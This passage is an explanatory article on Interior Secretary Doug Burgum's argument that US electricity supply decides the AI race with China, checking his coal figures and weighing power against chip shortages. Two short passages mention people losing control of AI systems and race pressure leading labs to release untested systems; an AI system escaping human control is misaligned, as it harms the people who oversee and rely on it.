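# Doug Burgum on electricity, energy dominance and the AI race with China

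## Who Burgum is and what his offices let him do

Doug Burgum is the United States Secretary of the Interior. He also chairs the National Energy Dominance Council (NEDC), a White House body that President Donald Trump set up in February 2025 to speed up energy production. Burgum argues that the United States is in an "arms race" with China over artificial intelligence (AI) and will lose it unless the country quickly generates far more electricity from plants that can run around the clock. Companies train and run AI models in data centers, buildings full of computers, and the largest now planned would each draw as much power as a city. Burgum usually compares their demand with that of Denver, which he puts at one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW).

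### From Great Plains Software to Washington

Burgum grew up in Arthur, North Dakota, a town of about 300 people, and worked at his family's grain elevator, according to Fortune (2025). In 1983 he invested seed capital in Great Plains Software, an accounting-software company in Fargo. He took it public and in 2001 sold it to Microsoft for $1.1 billion in stock. By then it had about 2,000 employees, 1,200 of them in Fargo, he said on the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He stayed at Microsoft as a senior vice president for seven years, by his count, then co-founded a venture-capital firm and chaired the boards of the software companies Atlassian and SuccessFactors. He recalls that the tech industry never used more than 1 percent of the nation's electricity during his three decades in it, and that he never attended a meeting on capital spending at Microsoft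 because there were none.

Burgum ran for governor in 2016 as an outsider, without the financial backing of North Dakota's oil industry (Stevenson and Anchondo 2025, *Burgum leans away from 'all-of-the-above' energy*). He won and served two terms, from December 2016 to December 2024. He spent much of the second term fighting the Biden administration over federal land, oil, gas and coal. ProPublica counted at least five lawsuits that North Dakota brought against the Interior Department during his time in office. On the day he left, Burgum put the number of cases against the administration as a whole at 30.

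Burgum ran for the Republican presidential nomination from June to December 2023, then endorsed Trump and campaigned for him. On January 30, 2025, the Senate confirmed him as head of the Interior Department, which his state had been suing. The vote was 79 to 18, with more than half of the Democrats in favor.

### Data centers in North Dakota

Burgum was recruiting data centers before the AI boom. The first ones mostly mined cryptocurrency, which involves running computers constantly. The largest was the Atlas Power center near Williston, in the state's northwestern oil country. The North Dakota Governor's Office put the project at $1.9 billion, with 240 MW of demand in the first phase and 700 MW in the third. A local cooperative, Mountrail-Williams Electric, would supply the power from a mix of sources. The developer expected a little over 30 permanent jobs.

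A second company, Bitzero, chose the state for its North American headquarters and planned 200 MW of data centers there. Its selling point was clean power. The North Dakota Governor's Office quoted the chairman of the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation on using the tribe's allotment of federal hydropower to meet Bitzero's zero-carbon mandate. Burgum praised North Dakota as a home for "clean energy data centers."

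Applied Digital was the company that turned to AI. Its first sites, at Jamestown and Ellendale, were air-cooled halls for cryptocurrency, according to the Minot Daily News (2026). The trade magazine Site Selection lists Jamestown at 106 MW and the newer AI campus at Ellendale at 400 MW. A third site, a $3 billion AI center of about 280 MW at Harwood, came after Burgum left the governor's office.

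The Williston and Ellendale projects had opposite effects on their neighbors' bills. In Williston, Atlas Power's demand pushed up other customers' rates because the grid had no spare transmission capacity and local customers had to pay for extra lines. At a state hearing in August 2024, the chairman of the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, asked how to avoid a repeat, and a fellow commissioner called the planning in Williston "a big miss" (Achterling 2024). Before Applied Digital arrived in Ellendale, wind farms there produced more power than the lines could carry away, so some of it was wasted. Applied Digital bought that stranded power, about 180 MW at the time, which cut local electricity costs by about $5 million in 2023, according to an analysis from North Dakota State University (NDSU).

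North Dakota as a whole had plenty of electricity in both cases, but the outcome depended on where the power lines had spare capacity. In 2019 the state generated 42.9 terawatt-hours (TWh, a measure of electricity produced over time) and used only 22.9, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Data Centers Study* (2026).

North Dakota's main incentive for data center developers was a tax break. The North Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 2137* (2021) exempts servers, software, cooling systems and on-site power equipment from sales tax in data centers of at least 15,000 square feet that were finished or rebuilt after 2020. It became law in April 2021, during Burgum's second term, and replaced a narrower exemption from 2015. Developers also benefited from a cold climate and light oversight, since the Public Service Commission has no authority over where data centers are built.

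North Dakota's sales-tax exemptions for data centers cost the state little before the AI boom. Dura (2026), in *Data centers in North Dakota have received millions in sales tax breaks*, reported exemptions of $5.4 million in 2021, $7.8 million in 2023, $15.3 million in 2024 and more than $65 million in 2025. The state tax commissioner counted 332 permanent jobs that data centers created or retained from 2021 to 2025. Even leaving out 2022, the exemptions come to roughly $280,000 per job, though the companies also pay local property tax.

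By Burgum's last year as governor, companies were proposing data centers too large for the state's existing power system. Data Center Dynamics (2024) reported that two companies, each worth more than a trillion dollars, had approached him and his commerce commissioner about AI data centers costing up to $125 billion apiece. Each would start at 500 MW to 1 GW and might grow to 5–10 GW. North Dakota's largest power station produces about 1.1 GW, and all the state's utility plants together have a capacity of about 9.5 GW. Government Technology reported that the data company would probably build its own huge gas-fired plant. Burgum now gives developers much the same advice.

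### Wind power and the carbon-neutral goal

On May 12, 2021, Burgum challenged an audience of oil and gas operators to help make North Dakota carbon-neutral by 2030, so that the state would take up or store as much carbon dioxide as it released. He wanted to reach that goal through innovation and ruled out federal mandates and state regulations, according to the State of North Dakota (2021). Coal and oil would continue under his plan, which relied mainly on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, where he said the state had room for 250 billion tons. Some of the carbon dioxide would be pumped into oil wells to push out more oil. That spring he had signed bills that created a $25 million fund for low-emission technology and let utilities recover the cost of carbon capture.

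Wind did well in the same years. In 2023 it supplied 36 percent of the state's electricity and coal supplied 55 percent, according to federal figures in the Washington Examiner's *DOI pick Doug Burgum’s ‘all of the above’ approach*. Burgum's Clean Energy Week proclamation of September 2024, carried by The Washington Times (2024), listed wind and solar among the state's strengths, backed by "reliable baseload" from fossil fuels. Baseload is power that can run around the clock, and Burgum counts coal, gas, nuclear and hydro as sources of it.

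Four months later, Senator Angus King of Maine raised this record at Burgum's confirmation hearing. Burgum replied that the state's grid was "super stressed," S&P Global reported. On some days, he said, the wind farms delivered 30 percent of their rated capacity, and on others the wind blew so hard that baseload plants had to stop producing.

Burgum has a point about wind's reliability on the grid. North Dakota has 4,250 MW of wind turbines, but according to the legislature's study, they receive credit for only about 700 MW because their output depends on the weather. Those turbines still provide over 30 percent of the electricity the state generates in a year. Burgum celebrated that yearly total as governor, but as secretary he talks about evenings without wind.

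Burgum's actions against wind power go further than his doubts about its reliability justify. In his first seven months at Interior, he blocked or stalled at least six major wind projects, one of them 80 percent complete, according to E&E News. In March 2026 he joined the head of the French company TotalEnergies to cancel offshore wind leases worth $1 billion and redirect the money to oil and gas, which prompted OK Energy Today's *Wind reversal for Burgum* (2026). Doubts about reliability are a good reason to build gas plants alongside wind farms, but a much weaker reason to halt a wind farm that is nearly finished. Wind was also no more reliable in 2024, when he was still praising it.

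### What the Interior Secretary controls

Roll Call reported at the time of Burgum's hearing that Interior manages roughly three-fourths of federal public land. Burgum often describes the department's holdings as a balance sheet: 500 million acres of surface, 700 million acres of underground minerals and at least 2.5 billion acres offshore. The secretary decides which of these acres to lease for drilling, mining or offshore wind. A company typically pays for the lease up front and then pays a royalty on what it extracts. The department also includes the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams and which Burgum calls the country's second-largest producer of hydroelectricity. Pipelines and transmission lines need Interior's permission to cross its land, even if only one mile of an 1,100-mile line is on federal ground.

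Most of the electricity system lies outside these powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, licenses civilian reactors. When David Friedberg, the *All-In* host, asked Burgum whether he could loosen nuclear regulation himself, Burgum said Energy Secretary Chris Wright's department had most of the responsibility for nuclear matters. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the interstate grid, including the rules on who pays for new transmission. States generally approve power plant sites and regulate what utilities charge. A gas plant on private land that sells to a private data center usually needs little from Interior.

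Burgum conceded at an October 2025 event of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, that even with faster federal permits "you still run into local and state conflicts" over transmission. The transcript is in FDD's *Powering U.S. Energy Dominance with Secretary of the Interior Doug Burgum* (2025).

### The National Energy Dominance Council

The National Energy Dominance Council gives Burgum a voice in matters his department does not control. Trump created it on February 14, 2025, by Executive Order 14213, *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (Federal Register, 2025). Burgum chairs it as Interior Secretary, and the Energy Secretary is vice chair. The other 17 members include the secretaries of State, Treasury, Defense and Commerce and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The order also gives the chair a standing seat on the National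 Security Council.

"Energy dominance" is the administration's name for its goal, which Burgum distinguishes from energy independence. He told the FDD audience that earlier presidents called the country independent if it exported more energy than it imported, even when it still relied on foreign suppliers for some of its energy. Dominance means meeting all domestic needs and having enough left to supply allies, so they don't have to buy from Russia or Iran. The order's opening section links the policy to leading the world in AI. It lists resources to draw on, including crude oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal heat and flowing water, but not wind or sunlight.

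The council has little formal power. Its job is to advise the president on producing more energy and improving permitting, and to recommend a national strategy. Within 100 days it also had to advise on what each agency could do under existing law to raise electricity capacity quickly, reopen closed power plants, approve gas pipelines into places such as New England and bring small nuclear reactors online. Agencies must give it the help and information it requests, as far as the law permits, but they keep their own legal authority. The council cannot issue a permit, overrule FERC or spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

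Burgum describes a much less formal body. He told Friedberg that the council was "a small tiger team," like a governor's economic-development office, which looks for critical projects that have hit a roadblock and gives them "concierge service" until they have their permits. At a July 2025 summit in Washington on the AI race, he invited anyone who was building an "AI factory," his preferred name for an AI data center, and lacked power to come and see his staff. He said they were mapping equipment shortages across the industry and urging turbine makers to expand, because some of them did not believe the demand was real. He also said the council was not "a group that writes papers," according to the rough transcript of Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 4*, though the president's formal request to it was mostly for a strategy, a market review and a set of recommendations.

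This kind of work can matter, because an official who can call half the cabinet may well free a project stuck between two agencies. It is also hard to audit, because another agency issues the resulting permit. The Department of Energy's *About NEDC* page sets out the council's functions and the related executive orders but lists no completed projects.

Burgum himself is the main source on the council's results. At the FDD event he said that environmental assessments which used to take more than a year now took less than 14 days, and that the government had completed full environmental impact statements, a longer kind of review, in 24 days. He named no projects, and his interviewer, Richard Goldberg, did not ask for any. Goldberg had helped launch the council and was its senior counselor until that August. Burgum also pointed to Trump's approval of the Ambler Road, a 211-mile gravel route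 to mineral deposits in Alaska, and to a minerals agreement with Australia signed that week. Both are public acts of the president, but how much the council contributed to either rests on Burgum's word. He also cited a pipeline to carry gas from northern Alaska for export to Asia, which was still a proposal with its first prospective buyers.

None of the three would supply power to an American data center soon, if at all. Of the steps Burgum cited, keeping coal and other baseload plants open most directly affects electricity supply. He credited that step to Wright, who had used the Energy Department's authority to do it.

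## Burgum's argument that electricity decides the AI race

Burgum has made much the same argument about electricity and AI since before he took office. He says that AI turns electricity into intelligence, and that the country that produces more intelligence will have the stronger military and economy. In his view, the United States leads China in AI technology but needs to add more electricity, because China is adding power much faster.

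### Turning electricity into intelligence

At the July 2025 summit on the AI race, Burgum explained why he dislikes the term "data center." An ordinary data center processes a purchase or an insurance claim, which matters to two or three parties, he said in Speak's transcript. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a building that runs it produces more intelligence every day, much as a factory produces goods. In a February 2026 keynote, published in FDD's *The State of American Energy Dominance* (2026), he said people had long turned electricity into light and heat and could now, for the first time, turn it into intelligence. *Burgum touts AI data centers, calls Iran war 'gift to the world'* (Orledge, 2026) reports that in Bismarck that May he described a supply chain for his home state. North Dakota would turn its gas into electricity and the electricity into intelligence,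 then ship the product out by fiber-optic cable, which he said nobody had yet figured out how to protest.

The factory comparison is fair for quantity, because a company with chips and a good model can run only as many copies of the model as it can power. The comparison is less useful for judging quality, because two companies can get very different results from the same amount of power.

In the May 2025 *All-In* interview, Burgum argued that AI matters for defense. He said the country needs AI for targeting to build Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, or stop hypersonic missiles, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Without it, he said, an enemy might wipe out the US fleet in the first hour of a conflict. He also told the Senate that producing less intelligence than America's adversaries would affect "every job, every company, and every industry."

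Burgum takes the American lead in technology as given. At a Pennsylvania gas-industry conference in 2025, he said the country was ahead in software and chips, "but it's also a battle for who can produce the most electricity," according to the Washington Examiner's *Burgum hails Pennsylvania as energy powerhouse at Shale Insight Conference*. He also doesn't think money is short, and put the 2026 capital budgets of the five biggest US cloud companies at over $400 billion. At its strongest, the argument is that if those companies have the chips, the models and the money, electricity is the main thing they still lack, and utilities that have seen little demand growth for decades are badly placed to supply it. This depends on chips not running short first.

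### From the confirmation hearing to the AI Action Plan

At Burgum's Senate confirmation hearing on January 16, 2025, Senator Steve Daines of Montana asked about delayed permits for three coal mines. Burgum replied that the country was short of electricity, especially baseload, according to Rev's *Doug Burgum Confirmation Hearing*. "Without baseload, we're going to lose the AI arms race to China," he said. He later told Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia that Americans could be just months away from skyrocketing prices. He complained that 95 percent of the projects waiting to connect to the grid were intermittent, meaning wind and solar, whose output depends on the weather and the time of day.

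Burgum argued that staying ahead in AI takes more electricity and that the electricity has to come from baseload plants. Many of his critics agree that AI needs more electricity and dispute only his choice of plants.

In March 2025 he told CERAWeek, a large annual energy conference in Houston, that having electricity was "the only way we win the AI arms race with China," according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Bosses Shrug Off DeepSeek to Focus on Powering AI Boom* (2025). He later recalled on *All-In* that the five biggest American tech companies had come to the conference with $300 billion of planned capital spending. He said he had told the energy executives that these companies were now their industry's biggest customers, weren't there to sell them software, and would do anything to get power.

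Burgum gave his fullest account in the *All-In* interview in May. Friedberg raised the subject by forecasting, without naming a source, that by 2040 US generating capacity would grow from one terawatt (1,000 GW) to two, and China's from three to eight. Burgum said this was the issue that kept him awake at night. In July Friedberg told Burgum and Wright that China was adding the equivalent of the whole US power system every 18 months, though his May forecast works out at one every three years.

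Senator David McCormick of Pennsylvania had told Burgum at the January hearing that he was planning a summit for energy companies, AI companies and investors. It took place in Pittsburgh on July 15, 2025, and companies announced more than $90 billion of investment in the state. Burgum spoke for only 96 seconds of the roughly hour-long event with Trump, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025). Administration officials used the day to promote Pennsylvania's gas and, according to E&E News' *Trump details $90B AI plan to transform Pennsylvania grid*, looser pollution limits for fossil fuel plants.

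Eight days later the *All-In* hosts helped launch the administration's AI Action Plan at their "Winning the AI Race" event in Washington. Burgum predicted that historians would credit an American victory to Trump's policy of "more energy fast." He said the country could lead in technology but had not been leading in electricity production, while China was building coal, nuclear and hydro plants with "no permitting issues." He wanted to build new gas plants and stop closing old ones, because nuclear power would not arrive within the next 24 months. Wright, who shared the stage, made most of the case for gas over solar. He also said the country needed to add more than 100 GW in the next five to seven years. Burgum gave no figure for how much would be enough to win.

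*Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the 28-page plan makes more than 90 recommendations. Building AI infrastructure is one of its three pillars, alongside faster innovation and international diplomacy and security. The plan calls for more AI data centers and a larger power supply to run them, which matches Burgum's conclusion. It also recommends limiting China's access to American technology, so the administration was trying to protect the technological lead that Burgum mostly assumes.

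### An "existential threat" greater than climate change

At CERAWeek, Burgum said the administration saw two existential threats to the United States: Iran getting a nuclear weapon and China winning the AI race. Global warming was not one of them, according to NBC Miami's *Trump administration sends a clear message to the oil and gas industry* (2025). Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming* reported that he named the same two dangers in April at a summit held by Semafor. In September, at Gastech, a gas conference in Italy, he named only the AI race. "The real existential threat right now is not a degree of climate change," he told reporters, but losing the AI race for lack of electricity, according to Schonhardt and Hiar's *Burgum* (2025).

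Burgum had given his reasons on *All-In*, where he described climate change as one degree of warming by 2100, which would make it distant and mild. He also expected innovation to solve whatever problems it caused, and innovation needs electricity. On this view, a country that gives up electricity to slow warming loses its best means of coping with it.

Burgum's description of the warming is wrong. The world has warmed by at least 1.2 degrees Celsius over the past 150 years, as Schonhardt and Hiar noted, so the degree he places in 2100 has already occurred. His point about innovation is better, but it is a reason to have plenty of electricity, not to favor any particular fuel.

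In the February 2026 keynote he instead questioned the warming forecasts themselves. He called the existential threat "a theoretical computer model" that he believed rested on incomplete data, but he did not say which data were missing. He also pointed out that nobody in 1926 could have foreseen the personal computer. That is a good reason to doubt any forecast that runs to 2100, including a confident one that inventors will have solved the problem by then.

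Shortly after Burgum's exchange with Daines at the confirmation hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii challenged his view of security, in particular the claim in his written testimony that Trump's energy policy would "end wars abroad." She cited two former defense secretaries. James Mattis had told senators in 2017 that climate change was affecting stability in places where American troops operated, and Chuck Hagel had called it a "threat multiplier" in 2014. Burgum said he had not known of their testimony. He answered that the concern with fossil fuels was their emissions and that carbon capture could eliminate the harmful ones. *Trump’s interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more* (Brown, McDermott and Dura, 2025) reports that he called climate change a "global phenomenon" when senators asked whether he considered it a problem.

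Hirono's objection also applies to the later comparison, although she was not discussing AI. If warming makes wars more likely, it is itself a threat to national security, and Burgum cannot treat the two as competing concerns. Skeptics said at the time that nobody had proved carbon capture at scale, and his answer to her looks weaker now. Thirteen months later, he used his keynote to celebrate the repeal of the Environmental Protection Agency's endangerment finding, which had supported federal limits on greenhouse gases. Without such limits, companies have less reason to pay for carbon capture.

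Burgum has not explained in any detail why second place in AI would threaten the country's existence. He came closest with the lost fleet in the *All-In* interview. When reporters Schonhardt and Hiar asked the Interior Department how the race posed an existential threat to people, spokesperson Aubrie Spady did not answer and called their questions "sensational and ill-informed."

Many AI researchers use "existential" for a different danger, which is that people lose control of AI systems or use them to cause a catastrophe. Burgum did not mention that danger in his July 2025 panel or his February 2026 keynote. He talked there about what AI could do for national security and human flourishing, and in Bismarck he talked about curing cancer. He cited the Mayo Clinic's use of AI to spot signs of pancreatic cancer in scans before a tumor is visible. The danger he saw was that China would get ahead.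 If powerful AI systems carry risks of their own, building them faster has a downside that his argument leaves out.

### How much power China added

Burgum's main evidence for China's lead is the amount of coal power it adds in a year. On *All-In* he said that China "brought on" 94.5 GW of coal power in 2024, equivalent to 94 Denvers, and that this exceeded the power of California and New York combined. At the July event he said China had added 94 GW of coal in the past year. Later, at the Pennsylvania gas conference, he put the figure at 93 GW.

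The number almost certainly comes from two research groups, the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) and Global Energy Monitor. Both favor a shift to clean energy, but they track coal projects closely, and 94.5 GW is their exact figure for the coal capacity that China started building in 2024. Chinese companies completed only 30.5 GW that year, according to CREA's *When coal won't step aside*. Burgum, or whoever briefed him, counted plants under construction as working plants, which overstated the new coal supply threefold.

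Gigawatts measure how much power a plant can deliver at one moment. Its yearly output also depends on its capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that it actually produces. Qin, Shearer and Schaepe (2026) calculated in *Built to peak* that Chinese coal plants averaged about 51 percent over the past decade. A gigawatt running all year yields 8.76 TWh, so at a rounded 50 percent, 94.5 GW of coal would yield 94.5 × 8.76 × 0.5, or about 414 TWh a year. The 30.5 GW that China completed would yield about 134 TWh.

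Solar and wind run at a lower capacity factor, which one can estimate from measured output. Carbon Brief's *Coal power drops in China and India for first time* reports that China's solar and wind farms generated 450 TWh more in the first 11 months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, or about 490 TWh at a full-year rate. China added 356 GW of solar and wind in 2024, according to CREA, and 434 GW in 2025, according to government figures in Manila Bulletin's *Why China is building so many coal plants* (2026). If builders worked at an even pace, average capacity in service was about 395 GW higher in 2025 than in 2024. Generating 490 TWh from that added capacity implies a capacity factor of about 14 percent.

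| Capacity in China | GW | Potential output, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, construction started in 2024 | 94.5 | 414 |
| Coal, completed in 2024 | 30.5 | 134 |
| Solar and wind, added in 2024 | 356 | about 440 |
| Coal, completed in 2025 | 78 | 342 |
| Solar and wind, added in 2025 | 434 | about 530 |

The solar and wind estimates are rough and may be a little high because builders did not work at an even pace. China installed 212 GW of solar in the first half of 2025 alone, according to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025*. Allowing for that would bring the 2024 additions closer to 400 TWh, which is still about three times as much electricity as the coal plants completed that year would yield, and about as much as the 94.5 GW of coal that Burgum described would. He was roughly right about how much new electricity China was getting from its building program,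 but wrong about its main source, which was solar and wind rather than coal.

Burgum's more recent coal figure was closer to the truth, though still about a fifth too high. In February 2026 he said that China had added 93 GW of coal "last year," or a plant every four days. China completed 78 GW in 2025, the most in a decade, or about one gigawatt every five days, compared with one every 12 days in 2024.

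Qin and colleagues found that China generated about 1 percent less power from coal in 2025, despite completing new coal plants, and that growth in solar and wind covered 94 percent of the rise in demand. The 342 TWh in the table is what the new plants could produce at the usual rate, but the whole coal fleet ran for fewer hours. Most of the new plants came from a wave of approvals in 2022 and 2023, after power shortages had alarmed officials.

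Coal recovered somewhat in the first half of 2026. China completed another 30 GW of coal power and began building 25.4 GW, according to *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026). Coal generation rose 3.4 percent, but coal's share of China's electricity fell to 49.7 percent, its first time below half in any first half-year. In July 2025, Burgum had said the share was over 60 percent and then, moments later, two-thirds.

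China also wastes a lot of the power it could generate. Qin and Shearer estimated that its solar and wind farms could have produced another 360 TWh in the first half of 2026 if the grid had taken it. Demand grew by only 258 TWh in that period. Much of the waste was in remote provinces such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, while coastal Guangdong and Zhejiang lost less than 3 percent. Ellendale's wind farms had the same problem on a far smaller scale before Applied Digital arrived.

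Even so, Burgum's broader point about China's pace holds up. In the first 11 months of 2025, China met a 460 TWh increase in electricity demand, more than ten times what North Dakota generated in all of 2019. In 2024 alone, China added nearly as much solar and wind capacity as the United States had installed in total by then. If the AI race depends on adding electricity quickly, China is well ahead.

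China's example gives much less support to Burgum's claim that the new electricity must come from baseload, because solar and wind supplied most of the growth. China has kept using coal, though. It had about 1,263 GW of coal plants in mid-2026, and since January its provinces have had to let eligible plants collect at least 165 yuan (roughly $23) per kilowatt a year for being available. The government says it wants these plants to run when supplies are tight and otherwise make room for renewable power, so they would serve as backup rather than baseload.

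## Whether power is the bottleneck, and which power to build

China's lead in adding electricity would settle the AI race only if electricity were the main thing AI companies lacked. American companies are short of it, which delays some of their projects, usually by months. Chinese companies have plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips.

### Evidence that power is holding up American AI

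Burgum said in July 2025 that forecasts of AI's power demand were, if anything, too low. Spending since then supports his view. In March 2025, five tech companies were planning $300 billion of capital spending. By June 2026, Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected America's biggest tech companies to spend some $670 billion that year on AI computing clusters, about 2 percent of US economic output. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *AI energy use* that AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, and that the record size for a data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, or 50 Denvers in Burgum's terms.

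Utilities cannot serve customers of this size quickly. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write that new generation can easily take more than five years to build and that grid connections also take years. Developers have responded by putting power plants on their own sites, "behind the meter" that measures electricity from the grid. Suppliers have firm orders for 75 GW of this equipment for AI, but it will power only about 3 GW of American computing by the end of 2026. Slow permits forced Oracle's Project Jupiter, a 1.3 GW site, and a Nebius site in New Jersey to switch hurriedly to fuel cells, which pollute less. A late pipeline also delayed Jupiter. These figures come from SemiAnalysis, which sells research on data-center power, but it names the projects.

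Chinese developers seem to have no trouble getting electricity. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and wrote that people there treated energy as a given, Fortune (2025) reported. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that policymakers should focus on "speed-to-power," meaning how fast a site can get electricity for its chips. Burgum's case is strongest on that measure, because a company with $25 billion of chips can't use them without electricity.

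### What it costs to get around the shortage

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power constraints will delay American AI by months, not years. It also argues that US power supply was flat for decades because demand was flat. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices have barely changed in twenty years, which is hard to explain if Americans wanted far more power than anyone could build.

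The second part of the argument is that power is a small expense next to chips. In the leading data centers, chips cost roughly ten times as much as power, so tripling the price of power raises the combined cost by about 18 percent, from 11 units to 13. A company that can afford the chips will pay that. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also from Epoch AI, concludes that US power supply will "probably" keep up, and points to a 140 MW data center that Elon Musk's xAI brought online in 122 days with gas turbines.

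Holbrook and colleagues think the grid is in worse shape than Epoch AI does, but their numbers lead to a similar conclusion. A power plant for a 1 GW off-grid data center costs about $5 billion. Selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90 percent, so the plant pays for itself in about 20 days. That revenue figure is for the most successful companies, and a less successful company would need longer.

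The same numbers show why executives complain so loudly. If the 1 GW site opens six months late, it loses $50 billion of revenue, ten times the price of the power plant. Epoch AI is right that power is cheap for these companies, and Burgum is right that the country should care about delays in getting it.

The shortage may also have less to do with generation than Burgum suggests. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) agrees that energy is the bottleneck but argues that America has enough electricity and struggles to get it to data centers. Williston had the same delivery problem, and more power plants would not have helped there.

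Data centers could also use the grid's spare capacity. Utilities build for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so most of the time they can supply more power than people use. Epoch AI cites an estimate that data centers could draw on 76 GW of this capacity if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. Epoch AI warns that the estimate may be too optimistic, since nobody has tried this at such a scale. Google has agreed to make such reductions in Indiana and Tennessee. But when PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed a version that could become mandatory, data center companies objected.

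### China's shortage of chips

Evidence from China is harder to reconcile with Burgum's view. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses meant to restrict Chinese companies' large-scale use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

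Its rival Z.AI is already late with its next flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better defenses against distillation, the training of a model on a more capable model's answers. The new rule could delay the launch until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same squeeze, and TrendForce reported a shortage of computing power in China in July, before the rule existed.

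If electricity decided the race, these companies would have had little reason to rent computers abroad. China left an estimated 360 TWh of solar and wind power unused in the first half of 2026. That averages about 80 GW, more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. Much of it was available in the wrong place or at the wrong time, but a country short of power for AI would not waste so much of it.

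Abundant power can partly make up for poor chips. According to Ma, Huawei's systems may match Nvidia's in raw computing but use more than twice the energy per calculation. In her example, the electricity for each calculation costs about 40 percent more in China than in the United States, even though Chinese electricity is cheaper. Because electricity is a small part of the total cost, China could afford the difference if it had enough chips, and its power advantage would then matter a great deal.

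Clever research can make up for some of the gap too. The Decoder reported that after Moonshot's Kimi K3 impressed Western researchers, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said a small, talented team had overcome much of its lack of computing power. He added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, which made part of the export controls pointless. The November rule targets that loophole.

So far, electricity limits how fast American companies can use their chips, while Chinese companies are still waiting for chips. Burgum's warning would come true if China solved its chip problem while American data centers were still waiting for power. That could happen in the 2030s, which is a good reason to build now, but it does not support his claim at CERAWeek that having electricity is "the only way" to win.

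### What winning would mean

Epoch AI repeats the common phrase that China will "win by default" and adds "whatever that means." The aside points to a deeper objection, which is that an AI arms race has no end. Companies release a new model every few months, and rivals catch up or fall behind, but no single release settles the contest. At the July 2025 summit, Burgum did not say what event would mean the United States had won, so no amount of electricity could be enough.

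Critics of this language also worry that it makes AI more dangerous. If Washington and Beijing each believe the other is about to pull ahead, both have a reason to skip tests and release systems they don't understand. The usual reply is that American restraint would not restrain China, and that the country in front has more time for caution and more influence over any international rules. This is a serious reply, but it works only if the leader uses some of its lead for caution, and Burgum treats the lead as a reason to go faster.

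### Burgum's order of preference

Burgum would first keep coal and nuclear plants open, then build gas plants as fast as possible, and leave new reactors for later. He distrusts wind and solar.

Simple arithmetic supports his first step. Wright told the July 2025 audience that owners planned to close 100 GW of power plants by 2030, while the country needed to add at least that much. Adding 100 GW while closing 100 GW would leave total capacity unchanged. Old plants also already have turbines and grid connections, which new projects have to wait for.

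Keeping a coal plant open still costs money. Owners generally retire a plant because they expect it to cost more than it earns, or because it needs repairs they don't want to pay for. The federal orders that stop plants from closing, which come from Wright's Energy Department and not from Burgum, leave those costs in place, and electricity customers are likely to bear them. The expense makes sense where a region is about to run short of power, but much less sense as a national rule, because a coal plant in one region doesn't help a data center waiting for a transmission line in another.

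Gas is a sound second choice, but it is slower than Burgum implied. He set nuclear power aside because it would not arrive within 24 months, but large combined-cycle gas plants, which use their waste heat to generate more electricity, would not either. Epoch AI puts their time from order to operation at 36 to 48 months, so a plant ordered in July 2025 would open between July 2028 and July 2029. Only smaller turbines, which take 18 to 24 months, would arrive in time, and in several federal examples they cost over 50 percent more.

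| Option | Time to get power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an old plant open | None | Running costs and repairs |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 months | Higher cost |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | 36–48 months | Long waiting lists for turbines |
| Off-grid solar with gas backup | About 2 years | Land; untried at gigawatt scale |
| Solar on the grid | 5–7 years to connect | No output at night |
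| New small reactors | About 10 years to do without subsidies | Supply chain still to be built |

Turbine makers are expanding production. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW a year by 2028 and Siemens more than 30, and together they should produce over 200 GW by 2030. But GE Vernova's backlog runs into 2028, and American customers account for only 20 to 40 percent of big manufacturers' revenue. At those shares, the United States would get 40 to 80 GW from the two companies, less than the 100 GW that AI alone may need by 2030. AI companies can outbid other buyers, which leaves fewer turbines for everyone else.

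They are also buying other kinds of gas-fired generators. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 MW each. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. This is roughly what Burgum asked for when he urged manufacturers to expand.

Wright expected three advanced nuclear reactors to start up at Idaho National Laboratory by the summer of 2026, but thought the industry would need about ten years to stand on its own. Small reactors would then reach that point in the mid-2030s, well after the years that Burgum says will decide the AI race.

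### Wind, solar and batteries

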